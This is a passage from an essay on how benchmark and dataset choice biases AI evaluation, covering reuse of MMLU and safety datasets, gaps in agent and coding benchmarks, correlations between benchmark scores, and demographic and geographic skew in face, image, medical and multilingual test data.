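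The MMLU family is still very popular. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, lists the 25 entries with the most runs. Four of them are versions of MMLU, with a total of 10,550 runs, or 18% of the runs in that list. An evaluator who reports MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU has three scores, but the questions come largely from one source. In the notation for dataset selection bias, making the questions harder lowers the scores $s_i$ but barely changes the weights $w_i$. Translation does change the weights by adding languages, but the translated questions still cover the same topics, such as American law.

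Safety researchers also reuse data, and more often than they used to. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of the 59 released in 2024, 34 (57.6%) took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 23.3% of those from 2023. For instance, all of QHarm, a set of harmful questions, comes from a dataset that Anthropic had released two years earlier. Röttger and colleagues see the shift as a possible sign that the field is maturing. This reuse also means that a count of new safety datasets overstates how much new material there is.

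### What developers report now

Developers of language models report far more benchmarks than they once did. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release of Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Kimi K2.5. Developers have many more to choose from. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) used an open registry that listed 248 in June 2025.

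Evaluators use benchmarks very unevenly. By May 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks from developers' own reports and leaderboards. They found 4,493 scores, or 7.6% of the 59,408 there would be if every model had a score on every benchmark. After they merged duplicates, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores remained, and 70 of those benchmarks supplied more than half of the scores. Most pairs of models therefore have scores in common only on the popular benchmarks.

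Stanford HAI took nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks on safety and other aspects of responsible AI, and checked which ones the developers of seven models had reported results on.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
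| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 places for capability and only 5 of the 63 for responsible AI.

The popular benchmarks change as models solve them. Akhtar and colleagues judged 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks to be highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them reliably. By August 2026, the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had stopped reporting MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Frontier developers now favour GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard expert questions) and the ARC-AGI puzzles. This makes comparison difficult for India's developers, whose strongest results are on benchmarks that the frontier developers have dropped.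 But a missing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, because a developer may also leave one out to save money or to look better.

Forty benchmarks also provide less information than forty independent measures would. In a denser part of their data, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation between models on shared benchmarks. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other public scores to within 3.93 points half the time.

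If scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, comparing models on a narrow choice of benchmarks may do little harm. But the result only covers benchmarks that developers or public leaderboards had chosen to run, and the scores are concentrated in mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use. Scores in this pool could be just as easy to predict from one another even if the pool left out an entire kind of use.

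### The few safety datasets that recur

Röttger and colleagues studied which open safety datasets developers used by reading what they had published about the 50 top entries on Chatbot Arena in July 2024, which corresponded to 29 model releases. For 13 of the releases, developers reported no safety evaluation. Across all 29, they used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was used for eight releases, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, for six. No other dataset was used for more than three.

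The five most popular datasets all dated from 2020 to 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review were from 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, ask a model to continue a piece of text, which is not how people talk to a chatbot. Developers mostly didn't use the newer datasets, much as Koch and colleagues had found in other fields.

Developers also test with private datasets. Eleven of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on undisclosed company data, and three relied on it entirely. Stanford HAI notes that the gaps in its table don't mean developers ignore safety, because they run internal tests and hire people to attack their models. But outsiders can't check whether these private tests resemble real use any better than the public ones do.

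### Why evaluators choose the same datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use is. They did not measure the causes, but they describe several incentives that would produce this concentration. The most obvious is that someone who tests a new method on ImageNet can compare the result with hundreds of published ones, whereas on a new dataset they would have to run every rival method themselves. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the evaluations that users run after a large language model is released can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

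Reviewers reinforce the habit of reusing familiar datasets. Critics cited by Koch and colleagues complain that researchers need record scores on established benchmarks to get published, even if a less familiar dataset would suit the problem better. Building a dataset takes a lot of work and earns less credit than inventing a method. In fairness research, where Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are the familiar choices, an author who uses another dataset may have to explain why.

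Prestige may have a similar effect. Koch and colleagues suggest that successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them attract more attention because they are already well known, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. They don't test this, and the same pattern could arise if those institutions made better datasets.

Access matters too, because few organisations hold large collections of medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Face recognition papers relied on eight main datasets. Four of these, which accounted for about a third of usages, had been funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn in a controversy over privacy.

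Ready-made software and leaderboards may matter as much as any of this. In the *Every Eval Ever* list, six of the seven most-run benchmarks have almost identical run counts, between 4,574 and 4,662. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, chose these six for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard and ran them on thousands of models, which probably accounts for most of those runs.

None of these incentives depends on whether a dataset resembles the cases a system will handle in use. The resulting scores are biased only if a dataset's inclusion is also correlated with how well models do on it. The direction of that correlation depends on why people chose the datasets, and the reasons can differ within a single release report. Developers have had the most time to work on long-popular datasets, so scores on them may be higher than performance in use. Developers who replace solved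 benchmarks with ones that current models fail are selecting for low scores, so their results may understate how well a model does on ordinary requests.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Concentration on a few datasets also has advantages. Government funders introduced benchmarks to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a period of disappointment with the field, because they wanted to know what their grants were achieving. A common test let them compare projects without judging each one's theory. Koch and colleagues credit benchmarking with helping the field move unusually fast, since researchers could agree on which methods worked without waiting for slower kinds of review.

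Shared datasets also let poorer groups take part, because a wealthy institution pays once to collect and label the data and anyone can then download it. But this gives wealthy institutions a lot of influence over which problems the field works on, so Koch and colleagues want funding for less wealthy institutions to build good datasets of their own. They doubt that rewarding dataset work would be enough by itself. Their figures on borrowing support this doubt, because most communities had already built plenty of datasets that few people used.

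Heavy use of a benchmark can also expose its faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate was only 2.5% for GPQA Diamond and 4.2% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs. Popularity may not be the reason, because the makers of both had checked their items carefully from the start. It also doesn't guarantee a low rate, which was 27.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. The agent makes mistakes too, and many of its reports did not match problems that people had confirmed. Still, an evaluator who swaps a familiar benchmark for an obscure one may get better coverage but more broken questions.

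The strongest evidence for using shared benchmarks comes from safety, where developers have few in common. Readers can compare GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 on most of the capability benchmarks in Stanford HAI's table, but not on the responsible-AI benchmarks, because Gemini 3 has no reported results on them. If each developer picked datasets to match its own users, each score might reflect that developer's product more accurately, but buyers would learn little from the scores about which product was better.

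Developers need to share some tests for their models to be comparable, but not all of them. If five benchmarks predict most of the other public scores to within a few points, a small shared set could be enough for many comparisons. Developers could then spend more of their budget on settings that the popular benchmarks leave out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against dropping the predictable benchmarks altogether, because running one can still reveal where a model fails or whether it has already seen the test data. But another benchmark from a familiar source will usually add less information than a first test in a setting that nobody has covered.

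## Which tasks the common benchmarks cover

Evaluators can find untested settings by measuring task coverage. They list the tasks in the target domain, match each benchmark item to the tasks it involves, and compare each task's share of the items with its share of real use. In the notation for dataset selection bias, this estimates the weights $w_i$ and the shares of use $p_i$. It doesn't measure the scores $s_i$, so it can show where bias might arise but not how large it is.

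The list of tasks has to come from outside the benchmarks, because existing benchmarks will cover everything on a list built from the tasks they contain.

Researchers often report a simpler figure, the share of task types that have at least one item in the benchmark. Suppose a field has ten equally common types of task, and a benchmark has 991 items of one type and a single item of each of the others. The benchmark covers 100% of the types, but 99% of its items test a type that makes up only a tenth of the work. A high share is therefore weak evidence of good coverage, while a low share is more informative because task types with no items can't affect the score.

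### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. It covered 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, and took its list of work from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation.

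Two taxonomies classify the work. The first has 23 job families, such as management and law, which contain 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve computer use. The second has 41 skills that recur across jobs, such as getting information, under four headings: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. An accountant and a nurse belong to different job families, but both spend part of the day getting information.

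Wang and colleagues estimated the shares of real work from 2024 US employment and median salaries. They weighted each job family by its number of workers, or by its total pay when comparing economic value. For each skill, they weighted the workers in every occupation by the skill's O\*NET importance rating for that occupation. The result estimates a skill's relative importance in the economy, not the number of people who use it.

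GPT-5, a language model, read each task's instructions and picked every job family and skill in the taxonomy that the task involved. To save money, the researchers sampled from the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 found a valid job family for 91.2% of them and a valid skill for 95.5%.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's matches. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on job families and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students from the researchers' own institution reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% and 93%. On either account, around one match in ten is doubtful. The students graded GPT-5's answers instead of matching the tasks themselves, which probably raised agreement, since a plausible answer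 is easy to accept. Some tasks have no single right answer. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing.

The benchmarks differ greatly in how much work they reach, and size is a poor guide to it.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Job families reached | Skills reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work in many industries | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
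| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| ColBench | Software engineering | 20,020 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated company | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 9 | 21.7% | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software bugs | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| **All 43 benchmarks** | | **72,342** | **56.5%** | **85.4%** |

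In the job-family column, all 43 benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 families. GDPval alone covers 11 with 220 tasks, while WebShop covers two with more than 12,000. Coverage looks better in the skills column, partly because labels like "getting information" fit almost any task and a single task can count towards several skills.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers a wide range of work because its makers organised it by official US industry sectors and had people write the tasks. Its tasks are also unusually mixed. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of a benchmark with tasks that draw on more than three job families, which only 8.5% of all the tasks in the study do. A benchmark built from one website, by contrast, mostly repeats one sort of work. But when a small benchmark covers many job families, its scores for each are less precise. If GDPval's tasks were split evenly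 among its 11 job families, each would have 20, and a score of 50% in one family would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

#### Where the effort goes

Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical family, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Job families in which most tasks are digital also get little coverage, so the fact that much other work is physical doesn't fully explain the gap. Management is 88% digital but gets 1.4% of the matched examples, architecture and engineering is 71% digital but gets 0.7%, and law is 70% digital but gets 0.3%. One match in ten is in doubt, so the 0.3% figure is imprecise, but scattered errors are unlikely to hide many legal tasks.

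Benchmark builders neglect management, which accounts for a large share of US earnings, much as they neglect low-paid personal care, so pay doesn't explain their choice of tasks either. Among skills, they favour getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment by the study's weighting, and largely omit interacting with others.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark builders favouring work that is easy to describe in writing and easy for a program to check. They don't test that explanation, but if it is right, this selection tends to inflate scores, because work that a program can check is also the easiest to train models on.

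The whole labour market is the right comparison for a claim about AI and the economy, but not for a company buying a coding assistant, which will be used only on code. The study also leaves out single-step tests such as exam questions, which cover some of the neglected fields better, and it includes only two benchmarks for physical work.

A benchmark can also include tasks from a field without covering its harder work. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct steps in recorded agent runs and found that, outside computing, business and office work, most tasks took six steps or fewer. A management task might be scheduling a meeting, for example, and a good score on it would be little evidence that an agent could reorganise a department.

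### Differences within coding

Coding gets the most attention of any field, so it ought to be the one where coverage is good. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, examined 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, all in the Python language. Each task comes with a reference solution, the change to the code that solves it, and they compared these changes on three measures:

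- **Spread** is the share of the project's folders that the change reaches.
- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by all added and deleted lines. A change that adds 30 lines and deletes 10 has a novelty of 0.75.
- **Centrality** combines four indicators of how much the rest of the project depends on the affected code, how much that code depends on the rest, how often developers have recently changed it, and how large and complex it is.

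Every pair of benchmarks differs on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differ on all three, even though both ask an agent to fix problems that users reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researchers counted any difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation, so some of these differences may be small.

FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench are all presented as tests of "feature implementation", but their tasks differ. FEA-Bench uses past changes that added new functions or other components, and it gives the agent their names. FeatBench uses only changes to existing functions and gives no such hints. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines from a working project and has the agent restore the lost functionality, so its novelty scores are close to 1. A team that mostly maintains old software would learn more from FeatBench.

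These differences matter for scores because, across six agents, successful runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality. The associations were modest, from 0.14 to 0.35 out of a maximum of 1. They also combine the effect of the change with the effects of other differences between the benchmarks, and more than half of the tasks come from FEA-Bench.

All of SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 Python projects, and 231 of the 500 in the Verified version come from one, the web framework Django. SWE-bench was once the usual headline test for coding agents, but it has lost some of that status. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports coding results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and several newer tests, but not on SWE-bench.

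Terminal-Bench uses expert-written tasks to test agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its tasks from 80,870 recordings that developers had shared of their own terminal sessions. Software inferred what each developer was trying to do, rebuilt the computer environment and wrote tests for the result. This process eliminated most recordings and left 1,530 tasks in 18 categories, compared with 241 distinct tasks in the first two versions of Terminal-Bench. TerminalWorld's reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which never appear in the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench. Managing cloud servers and coordinating software containers are common in the recordings but rare in the expert-written tasks.

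Chu and colleagues ran eight models on 200 of the tasks they had checked by hand. The models solved between 49.0% and 62.5% of them, while their published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 57.0% to 82.7%. GPT-5.5 fell from nearly 83% to 53.5%, below Kimi K2.6, an open model that fell only from 66.7% to 57.5%. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.20.

That correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only eight models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible. Each score on 200 tasks also has a margin of error of about 7 points, half the gap between the best and worst models. Coverage alone doesn't explain the drop in scores, because Chu and colleagues favoured longer tasks and specialised tools when they chose the 200 tasks.

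TerminalWorld's coverage also has gaps. People chose which sessions to share, and most of the recordings are planned demonstrations rather than debugging. The filters removed anything that used Windows, proprietary software or a full-screen text editor.

### How a source shapes its items

A list of task types can miss differences that come from where the questions were drawn. A benchmark of questions from AIME, a competition that bans calculators, would be listed as mathematics, and so would one full of the larger numbers that Bean and colleagues say language models struggle with. The difference matters less if the deployed system can use a calculator, but then the evaluator should test it with one.

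In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of benchmarks reused human exams or other existing material. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks. Exam setters choose questions for their own reasons, such as fitting the exam into three hours and giving each question one defensible answer.

Writing new tasks by hand can narrow a benchmark too. $\tau^2$-Bench tests customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a task's solution is a sequence of actions such as finding a booking and changing it. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matter of TASTE* that writing a customer's story first and then working out the actions it needs produces a narrow set of action sequences. They instead generated thousands of plausible sequences, grouped similar ones, and had a language model write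 a story around a representative from each group. Their version more than doubled the number of distinct combinations of actions.

One model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 82% and 94% on the original and between 28% and 61% on the new version. But Keren and colleagues also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and planted misleading records in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. We therefore can't tell from their result how much of the fall came from broader coverage and how much from greater difficulty.

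### One model on two benchmarks

The choice of tasks can change how capable a model appears. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. A reader might conclude from the FrontierMath score alone that the model could take over most skilled work, or from the Remote Labor Index score alone that it was of little use.

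The benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring as well as in type of task, so the gap of about 77 points does not measure the size of a coverage bias. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and a model that finds it gets the point. A freelance project might call for an animation or a set of architectural drawings, and one visible flaw could make the work unacceptable to a client. The model's mathematics score might be lower if mathematicians had to judge whether its full written argument was as good as an expert's.

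TerminalWorld allows a fairer comparison, because the same eight models worked in the same way and automated tests checked all the results. On average, they solved 87.5% of tasks that required setting up a computing environment and 28.1% of those that required making software faster. A test with equal numbers of both would give an average score of 57.8%, but for a user whose work was nine-tenths the first kind and one-tenth the second, the models would succeed 81.6% of the time. The two categories still differ in difficulty, but that difference is relevant to the user because it reflects how hard each kind of task is for these models.

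### Whether general ability carries over

Narrow coverage matters less if a model's results mostly reflect one general ability, because testing it on mathematics and code then also reveals a good deal about how it handles law and management. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five benchmarks predict most other public scores to within a few points, which seems to support this view.

Newer evidence also suggests that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model versions that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively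 correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79.

Zhu tested the objection more directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agent work, including GDPval, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models. A more detailed summary of the same scores explained 81%, so a single index leaves out some information. But when Zhu hid GDPval, the prediction could still use the other three work benchmarks. Hiding all four together would have better matched the situation of an evaluator who has never tested professional work.

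*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from the same leaderboard that Zhu used, so this result adds less support than one from separate data would.

These correlations show how models compare with one another, not how high any model scores. If every model scored 60 points lower on freelance projects than on mathematics, the two benchmarks would be perfectly correlated, but a buyer who expected the mathematics score on freelance projects would be wrong by 60 points. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

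Even as evidence about rankings, the correlations flatter the objection, because they cover models of very different ages. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other, and correlations shrink when the models are more alike. If a linear correlation is $r$ across all models, and the ones under consideration have only a fraction $u$ of the full spread on the first benchmark, the correlation among them is

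$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes the scatter around the trend stays the same. With $r = 0.79$ and a third of the full spread, $r'$ is about 0.39. A weak correlation among a few current models, such as TerminalWorld's, is therefore compatible with a strong one across the field's whole history.

The general factor may also have weakened as developers began to specialise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, on four older benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from the period after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. With so few models, this is only a hint.

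Why benchmark scores correlate matters more than how strongly they correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so progress on tested tasks brings progress on untested ones. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

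According to the essay, a second, much smaller pattern in the data is slight evidence that a model's abilities depend on what its developer chose to work on. Anthropic's Claude models did better on agent tasks than their overall performance predicted, and worse on vision and some advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. If abilities do depend on developers' choices, a model is less likely to do well on an untested task unless its developer worked on something similar, and developers have less reason to work on tasks that no benchmark measures.

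An evaluator could find an unusual task that no developer had trained for and check whether general capability predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

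## Which people, places and years the common datasets cover

A benchmark can cover the right tasks and still leave out many of the people who will use the system. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, and 20 of them, or 2%, show people from one group. A model that gets only those 20 wrong scores 98%, the same as a model that makes 20 mistakes scattered across all groups. The two would rank equally on a leaderboard, even though the first is useless for a whole group of people and the second is slightly unreliable for everyone.

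If the group makes up a share $g$ of the test set, and the model's accuracy is $a$ for the group and $b$ for everyone else, its score is

$$ga + (1-g)b = b - g(b-a)$$

The gap $b-a$ lowers the score only in proportion to $g$. When $g$ is 2%, a 30-point gap lowers the score by 0.6 points, which is usually within the margin of error on a test of 1,000 items.

A separate score for the group helps only if the test set contains enough of its members. With 20 photographs, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. To measure how well a model performs on small groups, an evaluator therefore has to include them in a larger proportion than their share of use. Weighting each group's score by its share of use then gives an estimate of overall accuracy.

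### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a test set to check three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that label a face as male or female. The existing IJB-A benchmark had photographs of 500 people, only about 22 of them darker-skinned women. The new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, had about 270. It contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these parliaments because many of their members are women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and the study grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together.

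| Group | Share of new set | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **Everyone in the new set** | | | **6.3%** | **10.0%** | **12.1%** |

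The mix of faces has a large effect on the overall error rate. If the groups appeared in the same proportions as in IJB-A and each group's error rate stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error rate would be 2.2% and IBM's 5.1%. For a population like the Senegalese parliament, in which every member was darker-skinned and 43% were women, Microsoft's would be 12.4% and IBM's 21.8%. A customer in Dakar who relied on the IJB-A-based rate for IBM's program would expect less than a quarter of the errors it would make.

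The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the differences. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. The portraits were well lit and mostly posed, so error rates on everyday photographs would probably be higher.

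All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The error gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, but no lighter-skinned men.

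The companies could therefore reduce the gap quickly once somebody measured it. It isn't clear how far the improvement extends beyond this test. The companies never had the portraits, but the published paper described them well enough for someone to assemble a similar set. IBM made its own version and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the repeat audit. IBM had counted only predictions with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the cases where its program was likely to be wrong.

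### Where photographs come from

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google found a geographic skew in general image datasets. They used web addresses and surrounding text to identify the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, a large public dataset, and for a smaller share of ImageNet. The United States supplied more than 32% of the located images in Open Images and around 45% in ImageNet. China and India together supplied about 3% in each, though they had more than a third of the world's people.

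To find out whether this mattered, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad to find web photographs of things like bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian grooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. The researchers also gathered photographs from 15 countries and compared the probability a model assigned to the correct label. The probability was consistently high for American and Australian grooms but varied much more for Ethiopian and Pakistani grooms.

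That comparison measures the model's confidence in the right label, so it doesn't give an accuracy for each country. It probably also understates the problem, because the researchers had used an image classifier to pick out relevant photographs, and a classifier that can't recognise an Ethiopian groom won't select a picture of one. The people in Hyderabad struggled with some classes, such as "infielder", a baseball position. Adding Indian photographs for those classes would not make the test more relevant to India, because the list of classes is American.

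*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial systems and one trained on public data, using pictures of 117 kinds of household item from the Dollar Street collection. Photographers for Dollar Street visited 264 homes in 54 countries, took pictures of ordinary household items and recorded each family's income. Each system made five guesses per picture, and people judged whether any of them matched the item's label.

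Object-recognition accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500, and all six systems showed this pattern. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for items in the United States than for items in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All five commercial systems labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as some kind of food. The systems also had more difficulty recognising toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

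Language is one reason for the skew. The makers of most image datasets search the web for pictures tagged with words from an English list. DeVries and colleagues ran the same searches in Hindi and got visibly different pictures. An evaluator could collect millions more images using English search terms and still miss most of what a Hindi search would find.

Part of the income gap, however, may come from the labels. Dollar Street labels some items by their purpose, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show pots that a family uses to keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds two labels to each image, one for the object's function and one for the object itself. A straw mat labelled "bed" in Dollar Street also gets the labels "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". A system that answered "mat" could be marked wrong under the original label, even though a blind person using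 it to identify objects might find "mat" more helpful than "bed". Broader coverage can introduce scoring errors that the narrower dataset didn't have.

### Where patients come from

Medical data are harder to share than web photographs, and hospitals with large research departments are much more likely to supply them. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic programs on American patients. They could identify where at least one group of patients came from in 56 of the studies. California appeared in 22 of these, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania came next with five, and 34 states didn't appear.

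According to Stanford HAI, 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from at least one of the three leading states, and about 60% used patients only from those states, which have about a fifth of the US population. These are percentages of studies, not of patients, and they describe training data. But if developers test a program on held-out patients from the same hospitals, the test covers the same places as the training data and can't reveal a problem elsewhere. Kaushal and colleagues didn't measure whether the programs did worse in the missing states, but they argue that this is a risk because diet, weather, exposure to chemicals and much else vary by place.

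*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a wider review of 171 studies of programs already advanced enough for clinical use, found that patients were similarly concentrated in a few countries. Of the 164 studies that reported a location, 28.7% drew on patients in China and 18.9% on patients in the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries supplied none. The Gini coefficient for patients across countries was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

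Public datasets have a different skew. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public abdominal scans, found that about 75% came from the United States, Canada and Europe, and 9% from China. Testing only on public scans therefore covers relatively few Chinese patients, although China leads the clinical studies. Neither source contains much evidence about patients in poor countries.

Readers can't check the coverage of many studies. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI and found that 84% gave no breakdown of patients by ethnicity. Among the American studies, 44% gave none. Without that breakdown, nobody can calculate accuracy for each ethnic group or tell whether the test included enough patients from each group to do so.

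### Languages and local knowledge

Translated versions of MMLU add languages but keep the original topics. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of MMLU's subject matter is tied to a particular culture. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and at least three people read each one. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers thought answering it required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect.

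By this test, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. When readers named a single culture, it was Western 86.5% of the time, and when they named a single region, it was North America 64.5% of the time and Europe 20.4%. The 28% figure weights every subject equally, but MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others, so the share in the full benchmark may differ. About 68% of humanities questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Every sampled question in the "moral scenarios" subject was culturally sensitive, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

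Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of up to 42 languages on the full sample, on the culturally sensitive questions alone, and on the sample without them. Leaving those questions out caused an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, though none in Italian, Japanese or Portuguese. Using only the culturally sensitive questions caused an average of 5.7.

The difference between 3.4 and 5.7 is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it looks. The questions without cultural content make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. Scores on the culturally sensitive questions are also noisier because there are only 792 of them, and noisier scores make models change rank more often. A model that got 70% right would have a margin of error of 3.2 points on these questions, compared with 2.0 on the other 2,058.

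Subject matter also complicates the comparison. Models did better on the culturally sensitive questions than on the rest, because the rest are mostly about science and medicine, where the models were weaker. In a smaller version of the benchmark, with 200 questions of each kind, models did worse on the culturally sensitive ones. Removing Western questions can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which questions remain.

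#### Results by language

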